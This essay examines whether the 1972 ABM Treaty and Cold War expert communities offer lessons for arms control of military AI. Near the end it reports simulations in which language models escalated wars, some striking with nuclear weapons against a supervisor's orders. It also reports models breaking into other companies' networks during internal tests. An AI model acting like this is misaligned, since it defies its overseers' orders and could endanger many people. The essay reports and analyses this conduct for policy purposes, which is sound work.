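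If Cameron is right, people seeking an agreement on AI should consider what the leading powers both fear from others, as well as what they fear from each other. The political scientist James Fearon expects very capable AI to leave nuclear deterrence between great powers intact. He sees the main danger in individuals and small groups using it to make biological or chemical weapons. Fear of such groups could lead the United States and China to cooperate, much as fear of new nuclear states led the United States and the Soviet Union to do so. Such cooperation would be more likely to produce rules about who may have the technology than limits on the two countries' own armed forces.

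Cameron himself thinks the United States should adapt the Cold War agreements to a world with more great powers, but he calls it an open question how far that can be done. China, for instance, measures its strength more by its economy and conventional forces than by its nuclear arsenal. He also stresses that officials discovered the superpowers' shared interests only through years of patient talks. This complicates the premise that advocates created none of the conditions, because although events caused the worries, the two governments had to learn that they shared them.

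### Do treaties only record an existing balance?

Some critics argue more generally that arms control negotiations don't change the military balance and "simply ratify" whatever balance already exists, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed warheads, is a clear example. In *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021), written shortly after he had been the most senior American official dealing with arms control, Christopher Ford points out that both countries had already decided on those cuts for reasons of their own.

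If most treaties are like this, a good record of compliance proves little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse much less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect somebody to break.

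Downs and his co-authors call the missing measure "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They use a simple model of a trade agreement to show why depth matters. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. Each would gain if both kept the agreement, but would gain more by cheating while the other kept it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so deterring cheating requires a longer punishment. If gains in the next period count for 95 per cent of gains in this one, sustaining a 5 per cent cut requires only two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

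The ABM Treaty fits this model fairly well. The agreement was shallow in the 1970s, when it required little of either country, but had become deeper by the 1990s, when the United States wanted a national missile defence. Russia could not impose a large enough penalty to keep the United States in the treaty. This is discouraging for military AI, because a treaty that required the leading powers to give up something they badly wanted would need stronger enforcement than the ABM Treaty had. Downs and colleagues find very little evidence that states can achieve deep cooperation without it.

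A shallow treaty can still be useful. Two states may each be willing to do without a weapon if the other does too, and a treaty can settle this between them. The model also takes the countries' preferences as given, but preferences can change. A government that decides a weapon isn't worth having may accept a strict limit with little need for threats, and the American arms control experts were trying to change minds in this way.

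Another complaint is that people study only famous successes. These had certain things in common, such as well-prepared experts, but nobody can tell whether those things mattered without checking whether the failures had them as well, and some did. Ford describes the League of Nations talks of 1926 and 1927 to prepare a general disarmament conference. Delegates spent long sessions on whether to measure air power by engine horsepower, by the load that aircraft could lift or by the number of air service personnel, and each method had supporters whose own air force it favoured. They also argued over civilian aircraft, which a country could convert for war. Attempts to define military AI face a similar difficulty. All the delegates' technical work didn't produce an agreement on limits.

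The political scientist Simmons finds similar problems in almost all research on how treaties affect states, because states write treaties for particular purposes and then choose whether to join. Researchers cannot assign the ABM Treaty to some pairs of rivals and withhold it from others.

The complaint about choosing cases is a good one, but it also applies to the sceptics, whose five conditions come from a single success. We can't tell from the ABM Treaty alone which of its circumstances were essential. To learn whether rough parity was necessary, we have to look at agreements made without it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States ten tons of battleship for every six allowed to Japan, and Japan accepted this partly because the Americans promised not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific. The treaty also involved more than two naval powers. Its limits collapsed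 in the 1930s, so a sceptic could still argue that parity between two powers makes an agreement last.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

Several writers have applied similar doubts to AI. In a 2024 briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Eoin McNamara reports the objection that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is a "false equivalence". Officials turn to a familiar case when they face something new and confusing, and critics think the comfort this gives them can be misleading.

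The paper describes several circumstances that have changed since the Cold War. The United States and Russia dominated nuclear arms control, whereas the United States and China lead in AI. Governments developed and guarded nuclear weapons, while private companies do most of the work on AI, and the American armed forces depend on them. Many of the experts who might advise on limits work for those companies or have money at stake. AI systems are also easier to copy than bombs, so stigmatizing dangerous uses may do less to stop their spread. McNamara still concludes that the comparison is useful within limits. He recommends that one power take a cautious first step and try to persuade the others to match it, an idea that dates from the Cold War.

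*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic about treaties. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned this collection of papers with the RAND Corporation. The editors report that the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. In the paper on governance, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that military and civilian AI look alike and that AI is used throughout the economy, so inspectors could check an agreement only by seeing secrets that no government would show them.

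Vaynman and Volpe think these barriers hold "regardless of political conditions". This goes further than the argument about the 1970s, since it implies that even the return of two equal superpowers with worried allies and tight budgets would not make AI controllable by treaty. But they also propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to mark military AI so that others could tell it from the civilian kind, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. If governments can choose to make military systems recognisable, one of the conditions for arms control is partly within their power.

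The pessimists disagree about which of the five conditions are missing. Vaynman and Volpe expect the United States and China to stay roughly level in AI, which would meet the parity condition. Others, including Dodge and Hochberg, regard China as clearly behind.

Karl Mueller writes in the same collection that nuclear mutual vulnerability may be unique, because a few warheads do so much damage and missile defence is so difficult. He accepts that AI might make societies vulnerable enough to create a similar situation. But a country that fell behind in military AI would not automatically keep the power to destroy its rival with AI, whereas the Soviet Union kept the power to destroy the United States with its surviving missiles. This is probably the greatest difference between the two cases, since mutual vulnerability gave both superpowers a reason to leave their cities undefended.

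### Arguments about what the adversary wants

Claims about context concern factors such as the number of great powers, the balance between them and the state of technology. Many sceptics instead make a claim about intent, that America's rivals want things no honest agreement could give them. The two kinds of claim need different evidence and lead to different advice. If the context is unfavourable, advocates might prepare and wait for it to change. If a rival intends to cheat, a favourable context would only make it easier to conclude a harmful treaty.

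In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, bases his argument mainly on states' intentions. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily sign a treaty with Britain or France but doesn't need one. It might need one with Russia or China, but they want to overturn the international order that it wants to keep. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, calls this the arms control paradox but thinks arms control is still useful.

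The ABM Treaty is an obvious problem for Gray's paradox, because two enemies signed it. Trachtenberg replies that the treaty was a bad one. American officials thought the Soviet Union shared their belief in mutual vulnerability, but he thinks it wanted to hold back American technology. He notes that the greatest build-up of Soviet missiles able to strike American forces came after the treaty. That is true, but it doesn't show that the build-up would have been smaller without the treaty. The United States was also adding warheads in those years. And even if the Soviet Union wanted to hold back American technology, the treaty could still have served both countries, since American officials had mixed motives too.

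Trachtenberg's argument doesn't support the claim that the treaty succeeded because of its time, since he denies that it succeeded at all. He also believes that Soviet leaders were hostile and cheated throughout the Cold War, so in his view hostile intent can't be what separates 1972 from today. His one claim about changed context is that the United States now faces two major nuclear rivals at once.

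Ford's history suggests how a third power can spoil an agreement between two others. In 1927 the United States and Britain failed to agree on limits for cruisers, partly because each was working out how many it would need against Japan. Ford, too, worries about governments that want to overturn the existing order. He concludes from the interwar years that arms control can do some good for a time, but that its effects are unlikely to last once the wider strategic situation worsens. He is sceptical about a treaty on autonomous weapons because he sees no workable way to define them or check compliance.

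Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, combine all these kinds of argument. They think China would gladly sign an AI treaty, for two reasons. The first is that Beijing intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey. The second is that China is behind in the race, both in the most advanced models and in the hardware that runs them, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They also make an argument about technology, in a passage they note was largely written by the AI model Claude. They argue that treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and electricity.

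A treaty is still possible when the country that wants it is behind in the technology. In 1970 the Soviet Union was also behind, in the electronics and computing that missile defence required, and was keen to limit such defences. The United States signed anyway, because Congress wouldn't pay for the system that American technology might have made possible. The leading country does need its own reason to accept limits, such as cost, danger or opposition at home.

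The evidence that China would cheat is also indirect. Dodge and Hochberg cite its conduct under trade agreements and an espionage campaign disclosed in 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude against about thirty targets, but neither example involves China breaking an arms control treaty. Their historical examples are more relevant. Germany violated the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and other governments knew but lacked the will to act. The Soviet Union also had a poor record of compliance. But Germany was a defeated country living under imposed terms, and American intelligence found the worst Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty, the radar at Krasnoyarsk, before the Soviet Union had a nationwide defence. Whether cheating ruins an agreement depends on how much a state can gain before others notice. With software it might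 gain a great deal, which is a stronger argument against a treaty than any general claim about Chinese character or communist law.

Dodge and Hochberg can't consistently dismiss successes such as the ABM Treaty on the grounds that AI is too unlike earlier weapons, and still draw lessons from failures such as Versailles and Soviet cheating. They could reply that the failures are evidence of how governments behave, which changes less than technology does, but the successes might be evidence of that too.

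### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if the sceptics are right that the ABM Treaty depended on conditions its advocates hadn't created, it doesn't follow that the treaty holds no lessons. Knowing the conditions under which an agreement is possible helps states judge when to seek one, and that knowledge applies wherever those conditions return. Lamberth and Scharre identify such conditions, arguing that arms control succeeds when states see a weapon's military value as low compared with its horror or its danger to stability, and when an agreement is also feasible.

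Rough parity and a reluctant Congress may have been necessary for the treaty, as the sceptics' first premise holds, without being enough to produce it. Somebody still had to decide which weapons to limit, how to define them and how to tell an illegal radar from a legal one. To conclude that we can learn nothing from the treaty about what to do, a sceptic also has to claim either that the conditions will not return for military AI or that preparation made no difference even when they were present.

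The claim that those conditions will not return is a forecast, and such forecasts have a poor record. In 1961 the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin, and by 1971 they had signed an agreement on the city's status. Mueller notes that many people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years also assume that the hostility between Washington and Beijing will stay exactly as it is. Both countries will eventually have new leaders. Vaynman and Volpe have a stronger case that the answer will remain "no", because it rests on the technology, but their own proposal assumes that policy can change how recognisable military AI is.

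Some evidence supports the claim that preparation made no difference. Nixon and Kissinger had little interest in the experts' theory, and Nixon used its language most freely when he was promoting an agreement. Moscow had its own reasons for wanting to limit American missile defences, which may explain why the talks settled on defences. But none of this shows that officials could have written a workable treaty without the earlier technical work, or that Moscow would have judged its interests the same way without years of discussion. Maas argues that organised experts can help bring about arms control, and a sceptic needs evidence against that claim, not only evidence that other factors mattered.

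The sceptic's best reply is that a conditional lesson is of practical use only if its conditions coincide reasonably often and people can recognise when they do. If, to use invented numbers, each of the five conditions held in half of all decades, independently of the others, all five would hold together in one decade out of 32 on average. Somebody who prepared for that decade would probably retire before it came, and the preparation might be out of date by then, as the League's debate about engine horsepower came to be.

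The real odds are better than this, because the conditions weren't independent. The Soviet missile build-up produced parity, made it plainer that both sides were vulnerable, and led American allies to wonder whether the United States would still defend them. It also isn't clear that all five conditions were necessary. If only two were, the same calculation gives odds of one decade in four. But the sceptic is right that advocates can't be sure what to watch for, since nobody can tell from a single treaty which two those were.

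The reply also depends on what a country gives up to prepare. Trachtenberg complains that the United States tends to delay or cancel weapons while it negotiates about them, which would be a serious loss if no treaty followed. Research on how to define or inspect military AI need not delay any weapon, so even a modest chance of a future agreement would justify it, provided the research would help when the opportunity came.

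## The case that actors can prepare for conditions they do not control

The best-known argument that preparation mattered comes from the political scientist Emanuel Adler. In *The emergence of cooperation*, he traces the ABM Treaty to a theory that American experts had largely worked out by 1960, when neither superpower was proposing to limit missile defences. Adler argues that experts could have so much influence because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Leaders couldn't learn from experience what might start or prevent such a war, so they relied on abstract models that the experts supplied.

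He describes the theory's progress from the experts to the treaty as a kind of evolution, in which governments select some new ideas and ignore others.

### From a theory to a treaty

Part of the theory came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, studied how well American bombers, and later missiles, would survive a surprise attack. His influence made vulnerability a near obsession among RAND's analysts. Economists such as Thomas Schelling added game theory, the study of choices in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. It helped them show that two enemies could both gain from an agreement, since neither wanted a war that began from fear or by accident.

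Physicists and engineers who advised the government on weapons reached similar conclusions in a different way. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was staff director of a 1957 study on protecting the country from nuclear attack. He became convinced that no defence effort, however large, could prevent enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match it. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite that October, President Dwight Eisenhower brought Wiesner and 17 others into the President's Science Advisory Committee, which gave them regular access to the White House.

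These groups called their approach arms control to distinguish it from disarmament. They didn't expect the superpowers to give up nuclear weapons, and they judged a weapon largely by whether it made a first strike more tempting. In autumn 1960 the journal *Daedalus* gave a whole issue to the subject. An enlarged edition published early in 1961 sold all 20,000 copies, which Adler notes was unprecedented for such a specialised work.

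John F. Kennedy's administration took office that January and adopted much of the theory. Wiesner became the president's science adviser, and analysts from RAND joined Robert McNamara's Pentagon. Many senior officers thought the theory odd. If vulnerable forces made a country quicker to fire, the United States, it seemed, should not aim at Soviet missiles or defend its own cities.

American experts took the theory to their Soviet counterparts at unofficial meetings. The best known were the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both blocs. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group on disarmament met for ten years from 1965.

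Progress was slow. Western delegates at talks in Geneva in 1958 often said they expected to convince the other side by logical argument. A few years later, analysts at RAND observed that Soviet military planners seemed uninterested in the technical approach to arms control. In June 1967, three years after Udaipur, McNamara's case for limiting defences still shocked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. The chief Soviet negotiator did not make much the same case until November 1969.

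The timing allows two explanations. The idea may have taken five years to reach the top of the Soviet government, or Soviet officials may have known the argument for some time and taken it up when it became useful, once the United States had decided to build its own missile defence. Adler lists several other Soviet motives for signing: the American lead in technology, the arrival of missiles with several warheads, the wish to make parity official, better relations with the West, and savings for the civilian economy. Most of these were external conditions. But even if Moscow wanted a deal for those reasons, it helped that both sides already had an argument for limiting defences in particular.

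### How much the experts agreed

Applied to the arms controllers, Adler's four criteria for an epistemic community look like this:

1. Shared values: preventing a nuclear war mattered more than being able to win one.
2. Shared beliefs about cause and effect, such as the belief that vulnerable forces make leaders quicker to fire.
3. Shared standards of evidence: a calculation of how many missiles would survive an attack, for example, had to satisfy critics who checked its assumptions.
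4. A shared policy aim, which was to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union.

The arms controllers met these criteria only loosely. Adler argues that they were several factions, united partly by having common opponents. These opponents were strategists who thought the United States could fight and win a nuclear war, and campaigners for total disarmament or world government. But some scientists who preferred disarmament accepted arms control as a temporary measure, and the peace movement sometimes helped.

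They didn't even agree about missile defence. Wohlstetter, whose studies had done much to start the theory, supported the Safeguard system in 1969 because it would protect American missiles from a first strike. In 1964 Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York had published an article arguing that the arms race had no technical solution. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, called the article "outrageous", and later helped negotiate the ABM Treaty as a member of the American delegation.

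This is encouraging for anyone trying to organise experts on military AI, because it suggests a group can be influential without being united. It also weakens the claim that the theory produced the treaty. Wohlstetter started from the same concern with vulnerability but ended up favouring a missile defence, so the theory alone can't explain why the governments chose to limit missile defences.

### Maas's lessons for military AI

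Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, applied this history to AI in 2018 and 2019. In 2018 he disputed the common assumptions that arms races in AI are inevitable and that states will ignore calls for governance that conflict with their perceived interests. He answered the second by arguing that small communities of experts, if properly mobilised, can catalyse arms control.

Maas's 2019 article draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions uphold them, and the second is that organised experts can "effectively catalyze arms control". The third is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that arise when the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw. Maas concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" over such systems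 are largely inadequate. If he is right, experts need to prepare something better than a rule that a person must approve each attack, because governments might agree to that rule fairly easily and still have the accidents.

One objection is that the experts of the 1960s happened to work in favorable circumstances. Maas accepts that nuclear weapons and AI differ in important ways but thinks the lessons remain essential. His word "catalyze" also suggests an answer, since a catalyst only speeds up a reaction between ingredients that are already present.

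Still, a single success shows at most that experts can make a difference, and is weak evidence of how often they do. Ord (2022) similarly notes that the invention of the atomic bomb might have gone differently a second time. He recommends treating that history like a traveller's account of a nearby land, as a source of warnings and ideas rather than a map.

### What advocates can do in advance

The history of the treaty suggests several kinds of preparation that don't depend on the state of relations between great powers:

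- Advocates can work out a proposal before anyone asks for it. Senators looking for reasons to oppose Safeguard in 1969 could draw on arguments that scientists had been making for years.
- They can find a minimum that their own side agrees on, as the arms controllers did by setting aside the question of eventual disarmament.
- They can take advisory posts and get to know officials, including legislators.
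- They can meet experts from the rival country regularly, so that each side understands the other's terms when official talks begin.
- They can do technical groundwork. Choosing how the treaty would measure radars, for example, took people who knew what made a radar useful for missile defence.

Preparation also appeals to some people who expect little from diplomacy in the near future. *Working with the Adversary*, a 2023 paper from the American research organisation CNA, calls the near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with Russia and China dim, and aims to make sure that American officials are ready for the few opportunities it expects. It treats the rarity of good conditions as a reason to prepare, while sceptics cite it as a reason not to bother.

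### What preparation is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when this reasoning works. Suppose conditions favourable to an agreement on military AI have a 20 per cent chance of arising in the next twenty years, and no agreement is possible without them. If they do arise, the chance of an agreement is 10 per cent if nobody has prepared and 40 per cent if experts have.

Without preparation: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

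With preparation: 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8 per cent.

The sceptic is right that failure is much more likely than success. Even well-prepared advocates fail 92 times in 100, and in 80 of those cases favourable conditions never arise. But preparing does make an agreement four times as likely, as the advocates claim. Without preparation, the chance of favourable conditions would have to rise from 20 to 80 per cent to produce the same improvement.

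The value of preparation is still proportional to the chance that conditions will be favourable. If that chance were 50 per cent, preparation would add 15 percentage points to the chance of success. If it were 1 per cent, preparation would add only 0.3 points, and the experts might do better to work on something else.

The calculation also assumes that preparation works regardless of context, which may be false because context may decide who gets heard. Suppose any government that wants an agreement can hire experts and have a workable proposal within months. Earlier work then adds nothing, because the chance under favourable conditions is 40 per cent with or without it. Or suppose officials listen to outside experts in only half of the favourable periods. The overall chance with preparation is then 5 per cent: 4 points from the periods when officials listen and 1 point from the periods when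 they don't.

The history of the treaty offers some evidence for this worry, since events the experts didn't control determined how much access they had. The scientists got their White House committee after a Soviet satellite alarmed Washington, and RAND strategists got Pentagon posts after Kennedy narrowly won an election. Nixon had little time for the science advisers he inherited.

However, it took the experts several years to work out their theory, and the Soviet Union longer still to accept any of it. No government could have achieved that in a few months by ordering it. The experts could also go to the Senate when Nixon's White House wouldn't listen. And the 20 per cent chance of favourable conditions may not be fixed, because experts can sometimes change what governments think they want. If preparation raised it to 25 per cent, the overall chance would be 10 per cent.

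### Scientists who had access and failed

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue in their report *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* that scientists had very little influence on nuclear policy. Langosco (2022) summarises the report and quotes two of its cases in *Linkpost*.

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project, hoping the goodwill this created would help prevent an arms race after the war. Bohr was one of the most respected scientists alive and got meetings with both Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt. Churchill rejected the idea at once. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but a month later he and Churchill secretly resolved to keep the project hidden, continue developing nuclear weapons after the war and put Bohr under surveillance.

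Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, tried to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japanese cities. In May 1945 he made his case to Robert Oppenheimer, who sat on the scientific panel advising the government on the bomb's use. Oppenheimer disagreed. Szilard then drafted a petition to President Harry Truman, which probably never reached him. Burja and Lerangis conclude that to affect decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) reaches much the same conclusion, but Lerangis wrote that essay too, so it isn't independent support.

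Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard found a more mixed record, according to *New report* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Szilard persuaded many physicists to withhold sensitive results, which probably slowed the German bomb project somewhat. The effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on fission, and several governments began nuclear programmes after he published it. In 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein also alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in response, but it doesn't seem to have caused the American project's later acceleration.

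These cases show that prestige and a meeting with the president can achieve very little, but they are weaker evidence about the arms controllers of the 1960s. Bohr and Szilard were authorities on how to build the bomb, and as a commenter on Langosco's post points out, officials had no particular reason to defer to them on how to use it. Bohr and Szilard also had only months to work, during a war and under strict secrecy, and they were asking governments to give up an advantage that American leaders expected to last. The arms controllers had made strategy their field, held advisory posts, and had more than ten years to work. They also opposed a weapon that many officials already doubted would work.

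The two groups did overlap. Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, who sat on Eisenhower's science committee, had both worked on the wartime bomb project. Adler counts Szilard among the people who most influenced the theory of arms control. Szilard remained outside RAND and the government, but he was one of the first to oppose missile defences, and people with better access took up his ideas. So some of the scientists who had failed in 1945 did better once they had a theory, allies and time. This supports the case for preparation, although the context had also changed. By 1960 the Soviet Union had its own bomb, and an American president had much more to gain from an agreement.

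The failure to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 gives a sceptic a stronger argument. A study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Langosco quotes in reply to the commenter, concludes that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have achieved such control, and that only "radically different historical circumstances" might have. In the terms of the invented example, this would mean that the chance of favourable conditions in those years was close to zero, so preparation could not have helped.

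Burja and Lerangis's conclusion is too strong. McNamara was a decision-maker in 1967 and still couldn't get talks started. Two years later, scientists with no decision-making power helped bring Safeguard within one vote of losing its funding. Langosco accepts only a weaker version of the report's thesis, that people who want influence need to understand well the institutions they are dealing with. This weaker version fits the ABM Treaty much better.

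### Whether theory or money moved officials

The American records raise a problem for Adler's account, in which the government selected the experts' theory and negotiated on the basis of it. That is a fair description of McNamara, but under Nixon, budgets influenced officials more than theory did. The Pentagon leaders of 1969 came to accept low limits because the Senate was reluctant to pay, and nothing in the documents suggests that they had come to believe in mutual vulnerability.

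The experts could still have influenced the budgets. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke publicly or advised the government on defence were against it. Many of them testified to Congress. In a 1972 article that Adler quotes, Michael Brenner judged that the scientists carefully separated technical questions from political ones in their testimony. Their testimony also discredited the administration's simple argument that more weapons meant more security.

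Nobody can say how many votes this changed, but it need not have been many. The Senate divided evenly on Safeguard, and five senators switching sides would have turned a 55–45 win for the administration into a tie. The Vietnam War was probably the larger influence, but senators who had turned against military spending because of the war still needed a reason to oppose this programme in particular, and the scientists had already prepared one.

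If this is right, the theory had its main effect through Congress. The scientists gave senators arguments, the senators threatened the budget, and the threat led the Pentagon to seek a treaty. Advocates of limits on military AI might then do better to work with the legislators who fund weapons than to look for a president who agrees with them.

The historian Benjamin Wilson is more suspicious of the experts themselves. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, describes Wilson's new book of the same name, which argues that specialists at universities and think tanks gained money and power by advising the government and campaigning for arms control. Wilson writes that a "doctrine of development without deployment" kept Cold War science funded. The ABM Treaty fits this description fairly well, since both countries could keep researching defences they had agreed not to deploy.

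Self-interest doesn't make the theory of stability false, and a limit on deployment was much easier to check by satellite than a limit on research. But Wilson's argument suggests that governments listen most readily to experts whose proposals leave research budgets alone. The same could happen with AI. Experts whose employers sell AI to armed forces may find it easier to recommend rules on using the systems than limits on building them.

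Experts also have trouble keeping cooperation going when politics turns against it. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, an American University study, examines the scientists and strategists who supported joint US-Russian nuclear programmes in the 1990s. Many of these programmes eventually faltered, and most explanations cite high-level politics and changing national interests. The study focuses instead on how the cooperation began, which it traces partly to the expert network. Such a network might well be able to start a programme but not protect it later. The ABM Treaty also eventually lost its American support, although many arms control experts still defended it.

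### Does military AI have an epistemic community?

At a major machine learning conference in 2026, Fujimoto and Benz argued that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control for military AI. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. They say diplomats need technical help because an agreement depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing. At present, nobody can verify that an advanced AI model won't make a decision that escalates a war.

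They cite two sets of experiments to show the danger. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival countries in a simulated world, where they could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, including nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't remove the problem.

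These were simulations, and armed forces now have access to much more capable models, so the results are weak evidence about how a current military system would behave. But studies like these could do for AI what Wohlstetter's work on bombers did for nuclear strategy, because they describe a specific danger that researchers in any country can test for themselves and that leaders on both sides have reason to fear.

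Fujimoto and Benz propose research in three areas. The first is verification, where they suspect that the amount of computation behind a military AI system is a better guide to its dangers than it is for AI in general, and want this tested before anyone bases a limit on it. The second is how adversaries could cooperate, including simulated negotiations among several parties. The third is finding the point at which people in a military organisation lose real control over its decisions, which could pass without anyone noticing.

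They also suggest that AI models could take part in international epistemic communities and help manage conflicting aims. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If nobody can tell whether a model is deceiving its own government, a rival government has little reason to trust the model's advice on a treaty.

The researchers who might answer this call don't yet meet Adler's four criteria. They may share some values, since few people want an AI system to start a war by mistake. But some AI researchers refuse all military work while others build weapons, a wider split than the one between Wiesner and Wohlstetter.

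They also don't agree on how military AI makes war more likely. In 1960 arms controllers could explain in a sentence why a vulnerable missile force was dangerous. For AI, the possible explanations include machines that escalate, machines that fail in ways nobody can explain to the other side, and surveillance that exposes an enemy's missiles, and each would need a different remedy.

Shared standards of evidence are even further off. Fujimoto and Benz concede that methods for examining the inner workings of AI models can't yet produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. Strategists in the 1960s disagreed about what the Soviet Union would do, but they could agree on how to calculate a warhead's effect on a missile silo.

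There are several competing candidates for a common policy project, including a ban on weapons that attack without human approval and limits on computation. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might, for its own safety, insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces, since an enemy's autonomous system could be more dangerous than its officers. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged that a computer warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. The arms control theorists of 1960 reasoned similarly when they argued that the United States was safer if Soviet missiles could survive an attack. Maas would object that a person at the controls may not prevent an accident, but the idea does give rivals a selfish reason to cooperate.

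Some people already use the term "epistemic community" more broadly. A new initiative described in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) calls on governments, AI companies, security experts and "the global epistemic community concerned with human survival" to shape the technology together before today's choices limit later ones. But concern about survival is a value, so it meets only one of Adler's criteria. A group that included governments and AI companies would also find it harder to agree on a policy than the arms controllers did.

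Fujimoto and Benz likewise take an international view, citing Pugwash as an example for scientists to follow and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a possible model for reaching consensus. But Adler stresses that the ABM Treaty grew out of a national community, which persuaded its own government before the ideas took hold abroad. Pugwash spread an existing theory that already had supporters in Washington. Unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts could do the same for AI, but the participants would first need ideas to spread and officials at home who wanted to hear them. American experts who fail to persuade the president can try Congress. Chinese experts have fewer alternatives, so their influence depends much more on whether the leadership wants their advice.

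The American call for AI researchers to lead also leaves open who would supply the strategy. The physicists of the 1950s knew what the weapons could do, but much of the theory of stability came from economists and other analysts at RAND. AI researchers could establish whether a model is likely to escalate or whether an inspector could detect a forbidden system, but they have no special knowledge of what would make a Chinese or American general feel secure enough to accept a limit. Fujimoto and Benz recognise this and urge AI researchers to learn how arms control specialists understand deterrence and stability.

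Such a community would probably also have less time. The arms controllers published their main ideas around 1960 and saw them in a treaty twelve years later, when missile defence still meant radars and interceptors. A definition of a dangerous AI system written today could be useless in two years. Inspection methods and working relationships with foreign experts should stay useful for longer, so they are probably better things to work on until governments are ready to negotiate.

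## How nuclear weapons and military AI differ, and which lessons this affects

Preparing for an agreement is worthwhile only if states could limit military AI. People who doubt this usually cite the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. These differences are real, but each undermines only some of the lessons from the ABM Treaty.

### One weapon and a general-purpose technology

A missile interceptor has a single purpose, while AI has countless civilian uses. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Armed forces also want to use it everywhere. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum in which the American defence secretary ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first".

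The ABM Treaty's fixed numerical limits are hard to copy for military AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting", and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. They also warn that rivals who can't measure each other's AI may each expect to win a war, which makes both readier to fight one.

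The ABM Treaty limited missile defences without limiting rocketry, electronics or computing in general, although missile defences needed all three. A treaty on AI could similarly limit a particular product, such as a drone that selects human targets, without settling what counts as AI.

### State programmes and private companies

The American and Soviet governments owned every interceptor that the ABM Treaty limited, but private companies lead the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz, following Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, warn that companies competing for first place may neglect national interests. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who can release a model that other people later misuse. She quotes two experts who find nothing comparable to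 such a release in the nuclear world.

AI companies can create risks even before they release a model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). If a model had broken into a foreign military network instead, that country's government might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack.

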